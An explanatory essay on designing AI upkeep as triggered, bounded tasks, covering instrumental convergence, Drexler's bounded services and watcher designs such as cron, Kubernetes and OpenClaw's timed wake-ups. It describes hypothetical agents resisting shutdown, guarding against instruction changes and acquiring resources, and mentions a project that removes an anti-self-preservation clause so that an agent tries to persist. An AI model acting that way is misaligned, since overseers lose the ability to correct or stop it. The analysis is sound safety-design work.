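# What keeps watch when AI maintenance is split into triggered, bounded tasks

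## Maintenance goals and the proposal to split them into bounded tasks

A maintenance goal is a goal to keep a stated condition true, and it is never finished. For example, a thermostat keeps a room at 21 °C for as long as it has power. An achievement goal is finished once a stated condition becomes true. For example, a driverless car's goal of taking a passenger to the airport ends on arrival. The terms come from research on software agents, which are programs that observe their surroundings and act on them to pursue goals.

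A maintenance goal, such as keeping a website online or a network secure, is never finished. An operator could give this work to a single capable AI system and leave it running. One proposal for safer AI replaces that permanent agent with many short tasks. A date or an alarm starts each task, and each task ends on its own. Some part of the system must still constantly decide whether to start a task, and the merits of the proposal depend a good deal on what that part is and what it can do.

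Molina (2026), in *What Is an Intelligent System?*, uses the car and the thermostat to separate the two kinds of goal, but most machines have both at once. The car has to reach the airport and avoid collisions the whole way there. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) calls the destination a "transient" goal and safety an "invariant" one, which the car must always respect and never completes. Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022), in *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, describe a Mars rover that performs a science experiment and then drops that goal. Wherever it goes, the rover must also keep enough charge in its battery to return to base. It has to monitor the charge, act early to keep it from falling too low, and restore it if it does. The two goals conflict if finishing the experiment would leave too little charge for the return, and the sensible course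 is then to suspend or abandon the experiment.

*Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) distinguishes reactive maintenance goals, where the agent acts once the condition has failed, from proactive ones, where it avoids situations in which the condition would fail. A robot with a reactive goal refuels after its tank has dropped below the threshold. The difference matters for upkeep because some failures can be foreseen weeks ahead and others happen without warning.

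### Why goals without an end are a worry

Goals of indefinite duration cause worry because of the other things that become useful to a system that has one. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that certain intermediate aims would help with a wide range of final goals, so many kinds of capable agents would be likely to pursue them. This is the instrumental convergence thesis. He listed five such aims: self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, developing better technology, and acquiring resources.

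A maintenance goal fits the thesis closely. Suppose a very capable agent has to keep a website online, with no end date. If someone switches the agent off in March, nothing will repair the site in April, so a plan in which the agent avoids being switched off scores better. Changing its instructions has much the same effect as switching it off. Spare servers, money and extra accounts all give some protection against future failures, and because the task never ends, there is always another failure to prepare for. All of this follows from the goal and the ability to plan, without any need for malice or fear.

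A mild version of the same reasoning is ordinary engineering. Molina describes a warehouse robot that detects a critically low battery and adopts the subgoal of going to a charging station, so that it survives and can continue its deliveries. The reasoning would become a problem in a system that could recognize that an off switch, like a flat battery, threatens its deliveries, and could act to avoid being switched off.

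Most of these aims are of no use for a small job that ends. An agent that has ten minutes to renew one security certificate gains nothing from continuing to exist after that, and acquiring servers would leave it less time for the job. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) centres his reply to Bostrom on this point. He notes that the instrumental convergence thesis covers a wide range of goals, but only those that concern the future and are indefinite in scope and duration. Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the current sentence, and that would remain true however much intelligence went into the translation. Drexler draws part of this argument from Bostrom's own orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, and so implies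 that a highly intelligent system can have a very small goal.

An achievement goal can be unsafe even though it can be finished. Drexler recalls a remark by Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, that an AI could pursue a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess by turning every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. *Task (AI goal)*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, uses the example of the sorcerer's apprentice in the Disney film. Mickey Mouse orders a broomstick to fill a cauldron, and the broomstick goes on adding water until the workshop floods. The order looks like an achievement goal, but it puts no limit on the broomstick's effort. If the broomstick acts to make it as certain as possible that the cauldron is full, one more bucket always adds a little certainty, and so does stopping anyone who might tip the cauldron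 over.

Arbital therefore reserves the word "task" for a goal that a system can satisfy as fully as possible by acting in a limited region, for a limited time and with limited effort. A "bounded task", in the similar sense used here, must have limits on its time, resources and scope, and a condition that ends it. "Make sure the server is running" has none of these, while "Restart the server, check that it answers, and stop after three attempts or ten minutes" at least comes close to having them all.

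A thermostat has a maintenance goal of indefinite duration, and it may run for decades, yet it does nothing to prevent being switched off. It only compares a reading with a threshold and turns a heater on or off, so it has no model of the future in which the off switch could be an obstacle. Duration alone therefore does not produce the behaviour that Bostrom describes. The danger comes from combining an indefinite goal with a strong ability to plan in one component. A designer can remove either the goal or the ability, and can choose differently for each part of an upkeep system.

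How much weight this worry deserves is open to dispute. The argument shows that self-preservation would be useful to a certain kind of agent, but not that a given system would notice this and act on it. Fourie (2025), in *Instrumental goals in advanced AI systems*, asks whether such goals are better seen as features to manage than as failures to eliminate. On that view, short tasks are still worth having as one way to manage these goals, but they shouldn't be expected to eliminate the problem.

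### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler's broader proposal was to picture advanced AI as a growing collection of services instead of the usual single powerful agent. Each service would perform some kind of task on request, such as translating a text, designing a part or testing a program. One of these services would develop new ones, so the collection could in time do everything people wanted from a general-purpose agent. He called this model "comprehensive AI services". Its services deliver "bounded results with bounded resources in bounded times", which he thought was already how services normally work.

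Besides the missing incentive for self-preservation, Drexler expects optimization to help keep a service within its bounds. By optimization he means the pressure during development towards better and more efficient performance. He argues that this pressure also constrains a system, though many safety writers had treated stronger optimization as a source of danger. A design that is very good at one job gives up what the job does not need, as a racing car gives up room for passengers. If an AI system's objective is limited in space, time and scope, and if developers also penalize the system for resource use and unwanted side effects, then further optimization should remove planning that goes beyond the task. Much of the argument depends on the penalties, because developers who reward only success create no such pressure.

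The remaining safeguards are outside the system. A component cannot use or pass on information that it never received. Digital systems can also separate doing a task from learning from it, so a service can perform the same task many times without retaining anything between runs. These controls work even when nobody understands how the model works internally, which makes them more dependable than an argument about its incentives.

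Drexler's claim most relevant to maintenance is that a system can work on a broad, long-term problem without itself having a long-term goal. For example, keeping a website online for ten years is a long-term problem, but on his account it should be possible to break it into small tasks that each end. He counts even the monitoring of services as a bounded task, which is the least obvious part of the claim when applied to maintenance.

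Drexler did not present the model as safe in itself. Firms and other organizations that use AI services would still compete for resources and defend their own existence, and AI agents that used the services might do the same. He also expected something like Bostrom's list of aims to appear across the services as a whole. For instance, people keep software that provides value, and competition drives improvement in hardware and software. He called these tendencies tropisms, after the way a plant turns towards light, and denied that they amount to a will, any more than an economy has one. Not everyone will accept that a set of services can never add up to an agent, and Drexler listed the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour among the subjects needing further study.

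In 2023 Drexler revisited the report in light of language models and judged that its abstract model had held up well. He had imagined specialized systems for specialized services, but language models were a general technology that could translate, summarize, write code or answer medical questions, and developers fitted them to particular roles through further training and instructions. He took this as support for the abstract model, since it showed that a system with broad abilities can fill a narrow role. Communication between models and memory that persists between tasks remained optional.

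He also conceded that general agents now looked easier to build than he had supposed, and he thought people would probably build them. He said language models had considerably, but not decisively, weakened his 2019 argument that one agent able to do everything would be more complicated than a set of services. His comments on goals are the most awkward for the proposal. Language models show that intelligence can emerge without goals, but they can also play the part of a system that has them, including one that plans to conquer the world. He warned that they might attempt the worst kinds of agent behaviour whether or not it was rational.

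That warning also applies to the argument from duration, which concerns what a goal gives a system reason to do. A model that learned from human writing might resist a shutdown ten minutes before the end of its job because characters in human writing often resist. A short job removes the reason to resist but not the habit, though it leaves the model less time and fewer tools to act on it. Since the arrival of language models, then, the case for bounded tasks seems to rest less on missing incentives than on externally enforced limits, such as a deadline, narrow permissions and a memory that starts empty.

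### A web service and its upkeep

A small hotel chain's booking site, for example, has to be available to customers at all hours. Its upkeep involves three duties.

The first is to renew its certificate, a small file that browsers use to check that they have reached the real site and not an imitation. Every certificate has an expiry date, after which browsers show visitors a warning page. The operator knows this date as soon as the certificate arrives.

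The site also writes a record of every request to a disk. When the disk is full, the site can no longer store anything, including bookings. Nobody can say which day that will happen, since it depends on traffic. But the disk fills at a limited rate, so a half-empty disk cannot be full a second later.

The last duty concerns the server, the program that answers customers' requests. It may crash at any moment, because of anything from a faulty update to a rare sequence of clicks, and a crash takes the site down.

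Each duty has its own deviation, a departure from the condition the operator wants to maintain, such as an expired certificate, a full disk or a dead server. Each also has a response deadline, the longest the deviation may last before it does unacceptable harm. For example, a booking site loses little if it is down for half a minute but loses a night's trade if it is down all night.

The simplest way to automate all this is to run one capable model permanently, tell it to keep the site up, and give it administrator access to everything. That puts an indefinite goal, strong planning ability and broad permissions in the same component. Drexler's proposal, applied to maintenance, separates them in stages.

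The operator first replaces the general instruction with a list of particular deviations, then picks for each one an observable sign that precedes it or, failing that, marks its onset. This sign, which may be a date, a reading or a message, is the trigger that starts a bounded task. The trigger for the certificate can be a date. The trigger for the disk is a usage reading low enough to leave room to work in. A crash gives no advance sign, so its trigger can only be the server's failure to answer, and handling crashes stays reactive while the other two duties become proactive.

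Triggered tasks require a watcher, which is whatever stays active between tasks and decides whether a trigger has occurred. It may be a scheduler (a program that starts other programs at set times), an alerting rule that compares a reading with a threshold (as a thermostat does), or another AI model.

The dispatcher determines which AI system a trigger starts and what permissions that system gets. In the simplest case, it is a fixed table that the operator wrote in advance. Much of the safety gain comes from the dispatcher, because it can give each system only the permissions its task needs. The system that cleans the disk doesn't need access to the certificate account, and none of the listed tasks requires customers' payment details.

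The last part is the responder, the AI system that the trigger starts. It does one bounded task and stops. If it reaches its time limit first, it stops and notifies a person. Any files, memory or settings it leaves for a later run to read are carried-over state, which a strict version of the design keeps to a minimum.

| Duty | Trigger | Responder's task | Permissions | The task ends when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
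| Certificate | A date some weeks before expiry | Obtain and install a new certificate | Certificate files, account with the issuer | The site presents the new certificate |
| Disk | A reading above a set level | Find files that are safe to delete, and delete them | Log and temporary folders only | Free space is back above a set level |
| Server | Several unanswered checks in a row | Restart the server; if that fails, read the logs and look for the cause | This server's program and logs | The server answers, or the permitted attempts run out |

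Little of this work needs much intelligence on an ordinary day. A short script can restart a server. A capable model becomes useful when the server crashes again right after the restart and the explanation is somewhere in ten thousand lines of log. Molina describes a gap that the system has to bridge between what a user asks for and the elementary actions that carry it out. For a thermostat the gap is narrow, since "keep the room at 21 °C" translates directly into turning the heater on or off. For "find out why the site keeps crashing" it is wide. The design assigns tasks with a wide gap to components that run only briefly, and leaves the rest to the component that runs continuously.

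Molina describes intelligent systems in general as running through a cycle in which they perceive their surroundings, assess the situation, decide what to do and carry it out. He notes that a reference model IBM published in 2005 for self-managing software has nearly the same stages: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. A permanent agent performs the whole cycle itself. In the split design, the watcher perceives and makes a first assessment, the dispatcher makes the first decision, and the responder does everything that requires judgment about the particular case. The split keeps the same functions but changes how long each part exists and how much it can do.

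Splitting the work also turns the maintenance goal "the certificate must always be valid" into a series of achievement goals, one for each expiry date. Each responder handles at most one of them, and no capable model in the system is instructed to keep the site online. But the series never ends, and something must start work on each goal. The watcher therefore has to keep taking readings even when every responder has stopped, and no condition marks its work as finished.

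This design raises two questions. Does it remove the open-ended function from the system, or only move it from a capable agent to the watcher? If it only moves the function, is the system safer with a simple component performing it?

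## The separate functions that make up standing vigilance

Neither question has a clear answer if watching is treated as one job. Keeping watch over the booking site takes at least seven functions: keeping time, sensing, judging whether a reading matters, dispatching tasks, remembering between runs, checking that the watcher works, and revising what to watch for. One component can perform them all, or a designer can divide them, for example by giving the timekeeping to a clock, the judging to a language model, and the revising to a person.

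### Seven functions

Keeping time means starting something at a set moment without anyone asking. For the booking site, this includes starting the certificate renewal on the right date and reading the disk every few minutes. It takes only a clock, a list of due times and a program that keeps comparing the two. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the scheduler checks every second for due tasks and queues them, according to Anthropic's *Scheduled tasks*. The check is the same whether the task sends a reminder or rewrites a database, so timekeeping doesn't get harder as the tasks do.

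Sensing means taking a reading. The watcher requests the site's front page to see whether the server answers, gets the disk usage from the operating system, and reads the expiry date in the certificate. Each reading stands in for the condition the operator cares about and may be a poor substitute. For example, a server can answer every check while its payment page is broken.

Judging means deciding whether a reading calls for action. For the disk, this can be as simple as comparing 82% with a limit of 80%. One unanswered check of the server may only mean a brief network fault, so the operator's rule requires several in a row. Other readings have no threshold. If a guest writes that the site charged her twice, recognizing a fault in the booking system takes some understanding of language, and a model that can read the message may still misjudge it.

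Dispatching means choosing a responder and its permissions. The dispatcher should also allow only one responder at a time for each server. Otherwise, if another check fails while the first responder is still reading the logs after a crash, a second responder could restart the server in the middle of that work.

Even a strict version of the split design needs some memory between runs. A condition such as "several in a row" requires a count. A limit of three restarts an hour requires a record of earlier restarts, which the responder cannot keep in its own memory because it stops running after each restart. Both are small items with a fixed meaning that a simple watcher can store. Files that one responder writes for later ones can hold much more, including plans and unfinished work.

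Someone or something also has to check that the watcher works. A crashed watcher sends no alarms, but neither does a healthy one when there are no faults, so the operator cannot tell from a lack of alarms whether the watcher is running. The usual remedy for this kind of silent failure is a liveness signal, a regular message that a component sends to show it is still working, but another component must then notice when the messages stop.

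Finally, the list of things to watch for goes out of date. A new payment provider brings another certificate, and a larger disk needs a different threshold. Revising the list may take only an hour or two a year, but the list determines what all the other functions watch for. In *CORAL* (2026), a system in which several AI agents work on open-ended discovery problems, the agents do part of this revision themselves. A manager program checks a shared folder for new attempts every five seconds. By default, it prompts an agent to reflect after each attempt and to consolidate its knowledge after every ten. An agent can change these intervals while it runs, or add a trigger with its own prompt. This is fairly harmless when the prompt is a reminder to reflect, but an upkeep agent with the same freedom could give itself new duties or stop watching for something its operator cares about.

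Most of the functions that run constantly need little intelligence. Revision needs a lot, but it happens rarely enough to wait for a person. Judging is harder to arrange because it has to follow every reading and sometimes needs a lot of intelligence too. The common designs for watching differ mainly in how they handle judging.

### Four designs

Cron, the standard scheduler on Unix-like operating systems, is perhaps the simplest watcher. Each line of its timetable pairs a time with a command, and every minute cron compares the timetable with the clock and starts whatever is due. It checks only the time, so a job that depends on any other condition has to start before it can check that condition. This works well for the certificate. Cron starts a small program every night, and the program exits at once if the certificate has more than thirty days left.

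Cron's simplicity has drawbacks. If the machine is off when a job is due, standard cron does not run it later. If the previous run has not finished, cron starts another anyway. If the site runs on five machines with the same timetable, five renewals start at once. Heroku's *Scheduled jobs custom clock processes*, a guide from a company that hosts web applications, calls cron ill-suited to systems that grow by adding machines. It recommends a single lightweight process that runs at intervals and passes the work to separate workers, because scheduling a job and executing it are independent tasks.

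An alerting rule adds sensing and simple judging. In Prometheus, a widely used open-source monitoring system, a server collects readings at regular intervals, stores them, and compares them with rules the operator wrote, such as "disk usage above 80% for ten minutes". When a rule's condition holds, Prometheus passes an alert to another program, which routes it to a person's phone or to software that can start a responder. The routing program tracks active alerts, so one full disk doesn't produce a new message every minute.

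Because Prometheus stores past readings, a rule can also do arithmetic on them. It can fit a straight line to the last six hours of disk usage and raise an alert if the line reaches 100% within the next four hours. The operator still did most of the judging when writing the rule, and the program only applies a fixed formula.

Kubernetes, an open-source system for running programs across many machines, uses a reconciliation loop. The operator describes a desired state, for example that three copies of the booking server should be running, and doesn't have to list the ways a copy might fail. A small program called a controller repeatedly compares the desired state with the actual one. If it finds two copies, it starts one, and if it finds four, it stops one. Each repair is a bounded action, and a failed repair needs no special treatment because the next comparison still shows the gap. When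 a program keeps crashing, Kubernetes waits longer before each restart, by default up to five minutes.

Comparing states lets a controller repair a failure even when a message goes missing. Suppose instead that the restart depended on a message that copy number two had crashed. If the network loses the message, or the controller is itself restarting at that moment, the copy stays down. No second message will follow, because a dead server cannot crash again. A controller that reads the current state will find two copies where there should be three at its next comparison, so a lost message only delays the repair. Duplicate messages are also harmless. Two reports of a single crash could lead a message-driven system to start two new servers, but a controller that compares states starts only the one that is missing.

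Engineers call the message-driven design edge-triggered and the state-reading design level-triggered. The terms come from electronics, where a circuit may react to a change in voltage or to the voltage itself. Kubernetes controllers do receive messages about changes, since waiting for the next full comparison would be slow. But a message only prompts the controller to read the current state of the object that changed, and after a broken connection the controller fetches the full state again.

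Reading states can also miss short failures. If the server crashes and recovers between two readings, the controller detects no fault, even though several guests may have lost their bookings. An operator who needs to know about such failures also has to keep a record of events.

An agent wake-up starts a model on a timer, and the model then has to check its situation and decide whether anything needs doing. OpenClaw, an open-source platform that connects a language model to a user's messaging apps and tools, calls this a heartbeat. The name is confusing because engineers also use it for a liveness signal, which shows that a component is working but does not prompt it to do anything. *OpenLife* (2026), a project built on the platform, lists the wake-up as one of three parts it takes from OpenClaw. The others are a permanently running gateway that connects the model to its channels and tools,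 and a set of text files that the platform inserts into each session because the model otherwise starts with no memory.

According to OpenClaw, the wake-up comes every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with certain kinds of Anthropic login. Ge (2026), in *Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems*, found the same 30-minute default in the March 2026 source code.

At each wake-up, ordinary code first decides whether to call the model. As OpenClaw described the mechanism in July 2026, the code checks that the time is within the permitted hours and that no scheduled job is running. It also looks for a checklist in the agent's folder and, if the checklist is empty, skips the call to save money. Otherwise, the model receives a standard instruction to read the checklist, follow it strictly, and not take up tasks from earlier conversations. If nothing needs attention, the model should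 reply with a fixed acknowledgement. The code looks for the acknowledgement at the beginning or end of the reply and discards the reply if it contains little else. Anything longer counts as an alert, which the code can send to the user.

The checklist might include the question "Is anything in the inbox urgent?" To answer it, the model has to open the inbox, decide what counts as urgent and report the result, so it does both the sensing and the judging. Each wake-up is a full turn with access to the agent's tools, so the model may also act on what it finds, in which case the same run both watches and responds. By default, the run takes place in the agent's main conversation, so the model sees its history unless the operator chooses a fresh session.

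If the checklist file is missing rather than empty, OpenClaw still wakes the model and lets it decide what to do. An operator who deletes the file to give the agent less to do may therefore give it more discretion.

Code can enforce some limits on a wake-up but not others. The platform ends a half-hourly wake-up after at most ten minutes, unless the operator sets a different limit, but the instruction not to revive old tasks works only if the model follows it. Ge makes the same criticism of the file where OpenClaw users write the agent's boundaries, because the model has to interpret the text and a well-crafted malicious message can get around it. Ge recommends fixed permission checks that run when the model uses a tool.

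For the booking site, a half-hourly wake-up would be far too slow to deal with a crash. The delay between readings, the judging and the repair must together take less time than the response deadline, and the delay alone could be 30 minutes. Waking the model more often gets expensive. By OpenClaw's estimate, a wake-up uses around 100,000 tokens (the fragments of text by which AI companies usually charge) with full conversation history, and 2,000 to 5,000 in a fresh session. Waking the model every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, would use 288 million tokens with the history and 6 to 14 million without it. A simple check can request the front page at the same rate for next to nothing. So it makes sense to leave crashes to a rule and use the wake-up for tasks such as guests' emails, where half an hour seldom matters.

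Other projects divide the work between code and model differently. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) compares the code of several AI companions and assistants. In an assistant called Leon, the model looks through its memory for matters worth raising and may find none. Code then applies thresholds, holds back notifications during quiet hours and restricts which search tools the model can use. A project called pulse lets the model choose between exploring, creating, contacting someone and resting. This suits a companion, but the same prompt would encourage a maintenance agent to find work when nothing was wrong. In Letta Code, a wake-up tool stores prompts for future turns. A clock still starts those turns, but the agent can set part of the schedule.

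OpenClaw has moved some of these functions back towards code and explicit instructions. Its checklist can include a table of tasks with an interval for each. Code works out which tasks are due and calls the model only if there are any. By October 2026 the wake-up had become one job in a shared scheduler, and OpenClaw's *Automation* recommends separate scheduled jobs for checks that need their own timing. The developers also removed an experimental feature that picked follow-up tasks out of conversations and delivered them through the wake-up, so users who want a reminder now have to create one. In the July version, the agent could still rewrite its own checklist if the user asked it to or gave it general permission in the prompt.

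| Function | Plain timer (cron) | Alerting rule | Reconciliation loop (Kubernetes) | Agent wake-up (OpenClaw) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping time | The timer | The monitoring program | The controller's loop, with messages about changes to speed it up | A timer, every 30 minutes by default |
| Sensing | Only the program that the timer starts | The monitoring program, which collects numbers | The controller, which reads the actual state | The model, through its tools |
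| Judging | Only the program that the timer starts | A threshold or formula that the operator wrote | A comparison with the desired state | The model, with a checklist |
| Dispatching | One fixed command for each line of the timetable | A routing table | A fixed repair for each kind of difference | Often nothing separate: the model that judged also acts |
| Remembering between runs | The timetable | Past readings and active alerts | The desired state and a record of recent failures | The checklist, other files and, by default, the conversation |
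| Checking the watcher | An outside component | An outside component | Standby controllers, and an outside component for the whole system | An outside component |
| Revising | The operator | The operator | The operator | The operator, and the model if permitted |

### The same division in agent programming

Researchers on software agents had to divide vigilance into separate functions long before language models could perform any of them. Many agent programming languages follow the belief-desire-intention model, in which an agent has beliefs about the world, goals, and intentions, which are the plans it has committed to. The programmer supplies a library of plans, each with a trigger, a sequence of steps, and a condition that must hold for the plan to apply.

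*Intention Progression with Maintenance Goals* (Wu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) defines a maintenance goal by four items: a name, the condition to maintain, the plans that can restore it, and a time after which the agent drops the goal. The time limit doesn't make it an achievement goal, because an agent that keeps a battery charged until Friday stops when the time runs out, without having completed anything.

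A reactive maintenance goal leads an agent to act only after a condition has been violated. In *Maintenance of Social Commitments in Multiagent Systems*, an agent that believes the condition has become false adopts a "recovery achievement goal", which is to make it true again. The maintenance goal produces actions only through these achievement goals, each of which begins and ends, like the tasks in the split design for the booking site.

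The interpreter, the program that runs the agent, does the watching. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (Bordini, Hübner and colleagues, 2020) describes it as an infinite loop. In each round, the interpreter takes in sensor readings, compares them with the agent's beliefs, creates an event for every difference, selects the next action and carries it out. The loop handles timekeeping and sensing, the plans' triggers and conditions handle judging, plan selection handles dispatching, the store of beliefs serves as memory, and the programmer does the revising.

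This loop reads the whole state in every round (level-triggered), so a missed reading does no lasting harm, but it creates an event only when a belief changes (edge-triggered). If the disk fills up before the agent has a plan that applies to a full disk, the event has no effect. A plan that becomes applicable later may never start, because the disk is still full and the belief doesn't change again. A careful programmer would have the agent check the disk whenever it adopts such a plan.

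Proactive maintenance goals require more of the agent, which has to predict a violation and act before it happens. Duff, Harland and Thangarajah (2006) developed an early method for this in *On proactivity and maintenance goals*. As Wu and colleagues describe it, the method uses summaries of the resources the agent's plans will consume to predict whether a condition will fail. It assumes that preventive measures don't interfere with the agent's other plans.

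Wu and colleagues use a battery to explain the choice between the two kinds. If the agent can predict how much charge its plans will use, the condition can be that the battery never runs flat. If it cannot, the condition has to be more cautious, such as a minimum charge of 20%, so that the agent can still reach a charging point after the charge drops below that level.

By this definition, the disk trigger in the booking example is a reactive goal with a cautious threshold. The operator made the prediction beforehand, by working out how fast the disk could fill and how long a clean-up takes, so the watcher only has to check whether usage has passed 80%. From the operator's point of view the upkeep is still proactive, because the work starts before the disk is full. This kind of foresight works without an intelligent component on duty, as long as conditions stay much as they were when the operator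 chose the threshold.

To compare the approaches, Wu and colleagues simulated a Mars rover on a 20-by-20 grid. The rover had to visit random locations, used one unit of charge per move, and could recharge at a depot in the centre. Its battery held 40 units. With a reactive goal, the rover could begin recovery once its charge fell to 20, which is about the distance from the depot to the farthest corner. With a proactive goal, it always had to keep enough charge to return to the depot. Every method reached all the locations, so the researchers compared their charge use. The reactive version of Duff and colleagues' method used the most, and their proactive version used less.

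The new scheduler, which plans by simulating many possible sequences of actions, did better than both, even with reactive goals. Good planning apparently helped more than early warning did. This gives only weak support for combining a plain trigger with a capable responder, because the scheduler could look ahead throughout the run and had to wait for a violation only when starting a recovery plan. The simulation also made waiting relatively safe. Wu and colleagues note that an agent with no other goals and no violated condition should do nothing, because waiting is the best way to maintain the current state. That holds for a rover whose battery drains only when it moves, but a web server can crash even when nobody is working on it.

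Bordini and colleagues address a different weakness, that reactive plans usually aren't tied to a goal. A cleaning robot may have a plan to go to its charger when its battery is low, but the goal of keeping the battery above some level exists only in the designer's mind. They propose that every plan should name the goal it serves and contain the reactive rules for that goal. The rules then apply only while the agent is pursuing the goal.

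Their example is an agent that asks others to bid for a job, collects the replies and awards a contract. In the usual style, the rules for handling replies are always active, so the interpreter wastes time on them before the agent has finished sending out the request. In the new style, the rules are attached to the goal of collecting bids and stop applying when everyone has replied or four seconds have passed. The new version also ran faster in a test with eleven bidders, though Bordini and colleagues acknowledge that the gain could be specific to this application.

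In maintenance, a reaction tied to a goal is temporary only if the goal is temporary. While a responder is clearing the disk, a rule can stop the deletion if bookings begin to fail, and the rule disappears when the task ends. But the rule that restarts a crashed server serves the goal of keeping the site up, so it lasts as long as that goal does.

Naming the goal also has a safety drawback. Bordini and colleagues want explicit goals partly so that agents can reason about them while running. A thermostat's goal stays in its designer's mind, which is an advantage because the device has no goal to reason about.

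### A process, a function or a goal

People who describe a system as always on may mean that a process, a function or a goal persists. A process is a running program, which occupies memory and can act at any moment. A function persists if something will perform it whenever it is needed, even if no single process keeps running. A goal persists if the system keeps a representation of it that continues to guide its actions.

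Cloudflare, a company that runs websites and applications for its customers, illustrates the difference in *Long-running agents* with a project manager agent that "exists continuously but runs intermittently". The agent stays with a project for weeks or months, checks deadlines every morning at nine and updates its progress records every half hour. It mostly isn't running in between. According to Cloudflare's *Schedule tasks*, the platform removes an idle agent from memory after about 70 to 140 seconds. Any timer inside the agent's own process is lost, but its database survives, including its list of scheduled tasks. When an alarm, an email or a web request arrives, the platform loads the saved state and passes the event to the agent.

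Cloudflare's main reason for this arrangement is cost. If 10,000 agents are each active 1% of the time, about 100 are running at any moment, and the customer doesn't pay for the idle ones.

The project manager resembles a responder in that no process of its own persists. Its function persists because Cloudflare's platform keeps the time and receives the messages, and its goal persists as a task list and a plan in the database. The worry about goals of indefinite duration concerns the persistence of the goal. An agent that sleeps 99% of the time can still favour plans that protect its ability to finish a project months from now, provided it finds that goal again each time it wakes.

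Cron is the reverse case. Its process and its function may both last for years, but it has no goal to plan for. A Kubernetes controller falls between the two. It has an explicit record of what must remain true, but only a few fixed actions for making it so.

In OpenClaw, the timer and the gateway keep the function running, while text files hold the goals. These files can include standing orders, which give the agent permanent authority over defined areas of work. The platform inserts these orders into every session. A goal in a file has no effect by itself. If the operator turns off the wake-up, the checklist stays on the disk, but OpenClaw leaves it out of the agent's ordinary sessions.

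*OpenLife* keeps OpenClaw's gateway, timed wake-up and text files, but changes the goal to creating an agent that could attempt to persist by its own efforts. It removes or reverses several defaults that discourage such behaviour, including a clause against self-preservation and the habit of staying silent unless someone addresses the agent. The same kind of timer can therefore wake an assistant with a short checklist or an agent that is trying to keep itself going.

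## Whether the watching disappears or only moves

Cron, Prometheus, Kubernetes and OpenClaw all keep something running after a responder has stopped. A short argument supports the view that this is unavoidable given what upkeep is, rather than something better engineering might remove.

### The argument that it only moves

The argument has four premises:

1. The condition has to hold indefinitely, or at least for longer than any one responder may run.
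2. A deviation can begin when no responder is running.
3. Someone or something must correct the deviation before its response deadline.
4. A responder that is not running cannot start itself.

Suppose the booking server crashes at three in the morning, hours after the last responder finished. The repair has to start soon, but a program that isn't running can't notice the crash or act on it, so something else has to start the responder. Since a crash could come at any hour, whatever starts the responder has to be ready at all hours. Splitting the work into bounded tasks therefore moves the watching to another part of the system rather than removing it.

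This conclusion requires only that something be ready, which need not involve a running process, let alone an intelligent one. A fuse can stay ready for decades without doing anything, because the excess current it guards against also supplies the heat that melts it. A device that acts when a signal stops has to be ready in the same way. Different things can also be ready at different times, and none of them needs a goal.

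Each premise has exceptions. First, no service lasts forever. The hotel chain will one day close its booking site, and the watching can stop that day. But if the site lasts ten years and a responder may run for at most three hours, any one responder's run covers almost none of that time. A finite life removes the need for a separate watcher only if one bounded task can cover all of it. For example, a responder with a six-hour limit could put up a conference registration page that is needed for a single afternoon, watch it and take it down. An operator who keeps raising the limit to cover longer events will end up with the permanent agent that the split design was supposed to replace.

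The operator could also start each responder just before the previous one stops, so that there is never a gap. Night guards work in shifts like this to keep a post staffed. However, a succession of capable models then does the watching, and something still has to start each one on schedule.

Some deviations, such as the certificate's expiry, come on a known date. Until then, only the date and a working clock have to persist, which is much less than keeping a sensor running. But issuers sometimes revoke a certificate early, for instance after finding they issued it by mistake, and that can't be predicted from a calendar.

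An operator can also make a deviation impossible. If the server writes its request records to a file of fixed size, and overwrites the oldest entries when it reaches the end, those records cannot fill the disk. The server still checks its position in the file at every write, but the same writing that could otherwise fill the disk triggers that check, so there is no separate watcher, trigger or responder. The server also loses old records, which may matter if the hotel chain wants to investigate a break-in. The separate watching disappeared because the operator changed the site, and dividing an agent's work into shorter tasks would not have removed it.

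A long response deadline lets the watcher look less often. If an outdated photograph of a hotel lobby does no harm for a month, a person can check the photographs on the first of each month, and nothing has to watch them in between, but somebody has to remember to check. If nobody has scheduled a check, the site probably relies on watchers that nobody has listed as part of the system, such as guests who notice a broken page and phone reception, and the receptionist who judges what they report.

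A stopped responder cannot start itself, but it can schedule its next run before it stops. Claude Code does this when a user requests a repeated task without giving an interval. According to Anthropic, after each run Claude picks a delay of between one minute and one hour based on what it observed. It waits a short time if a software build is about to finish and longer if nothing is pending. The next run still depends on a scheduler, which holds the booking while the model is stopped. As rickhigh notes in *Claude Code*, pressing the Escape key during the wait cancels the booking.

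That scheduler is tied to a session of the program. For schedules that must outlast the session, Anthropic refers users to other schedulers, including a cloud service that it says works even when the user's computer is off. The clock then runs on another machine. Such a self-renewing series may or may not still count as bounded, but it needs a clock that keeps running after each run ends.

### Drexler's claim that monitoring is bounded

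Drexler's 2019 report seems to contradict this argument. He lists the work that keeps a collection of AI services going: consulting users, choosing and configuring systems, supplying resources, monitoring service quality, combining data from many tasks, and upgrading the systems. He calls these tasks "metalevel" because they concern other tasks, and considers them "likewise bounded in scope and duration". If he is right about monitoring, the watcher's job is bounded too, and nothing open-ended remains in the system.

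He bases this conclusion on what services need in practice. For example, developing a service and providing it are separate tasks, and someone has to complete each without undue cost or delay. He calls the passage a brief sketch and offers no separate argument for monitoring, but one is easy to supply. A check of the booking site takes about a second, uses little computing and ends with a result. A monthly review of guests' complaints takes longer but also ends. A highly intelligent system could do either job without any stake in what happens the month after.

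Checking can continue indefinitely even though each check ends, just as a hospital stays open though every shift ends. If the operator orders 1,000 checks, nothing watches the site after the last one. If the operator wants checks for as long as the site exists, something has to start check 1,001 and every check after it. A bounded task could do this, such as a job that sets up each month's checks, but then something has to start that job every month. Adding more layers doesn't remove the need for a part that keeps running, such as a clock.

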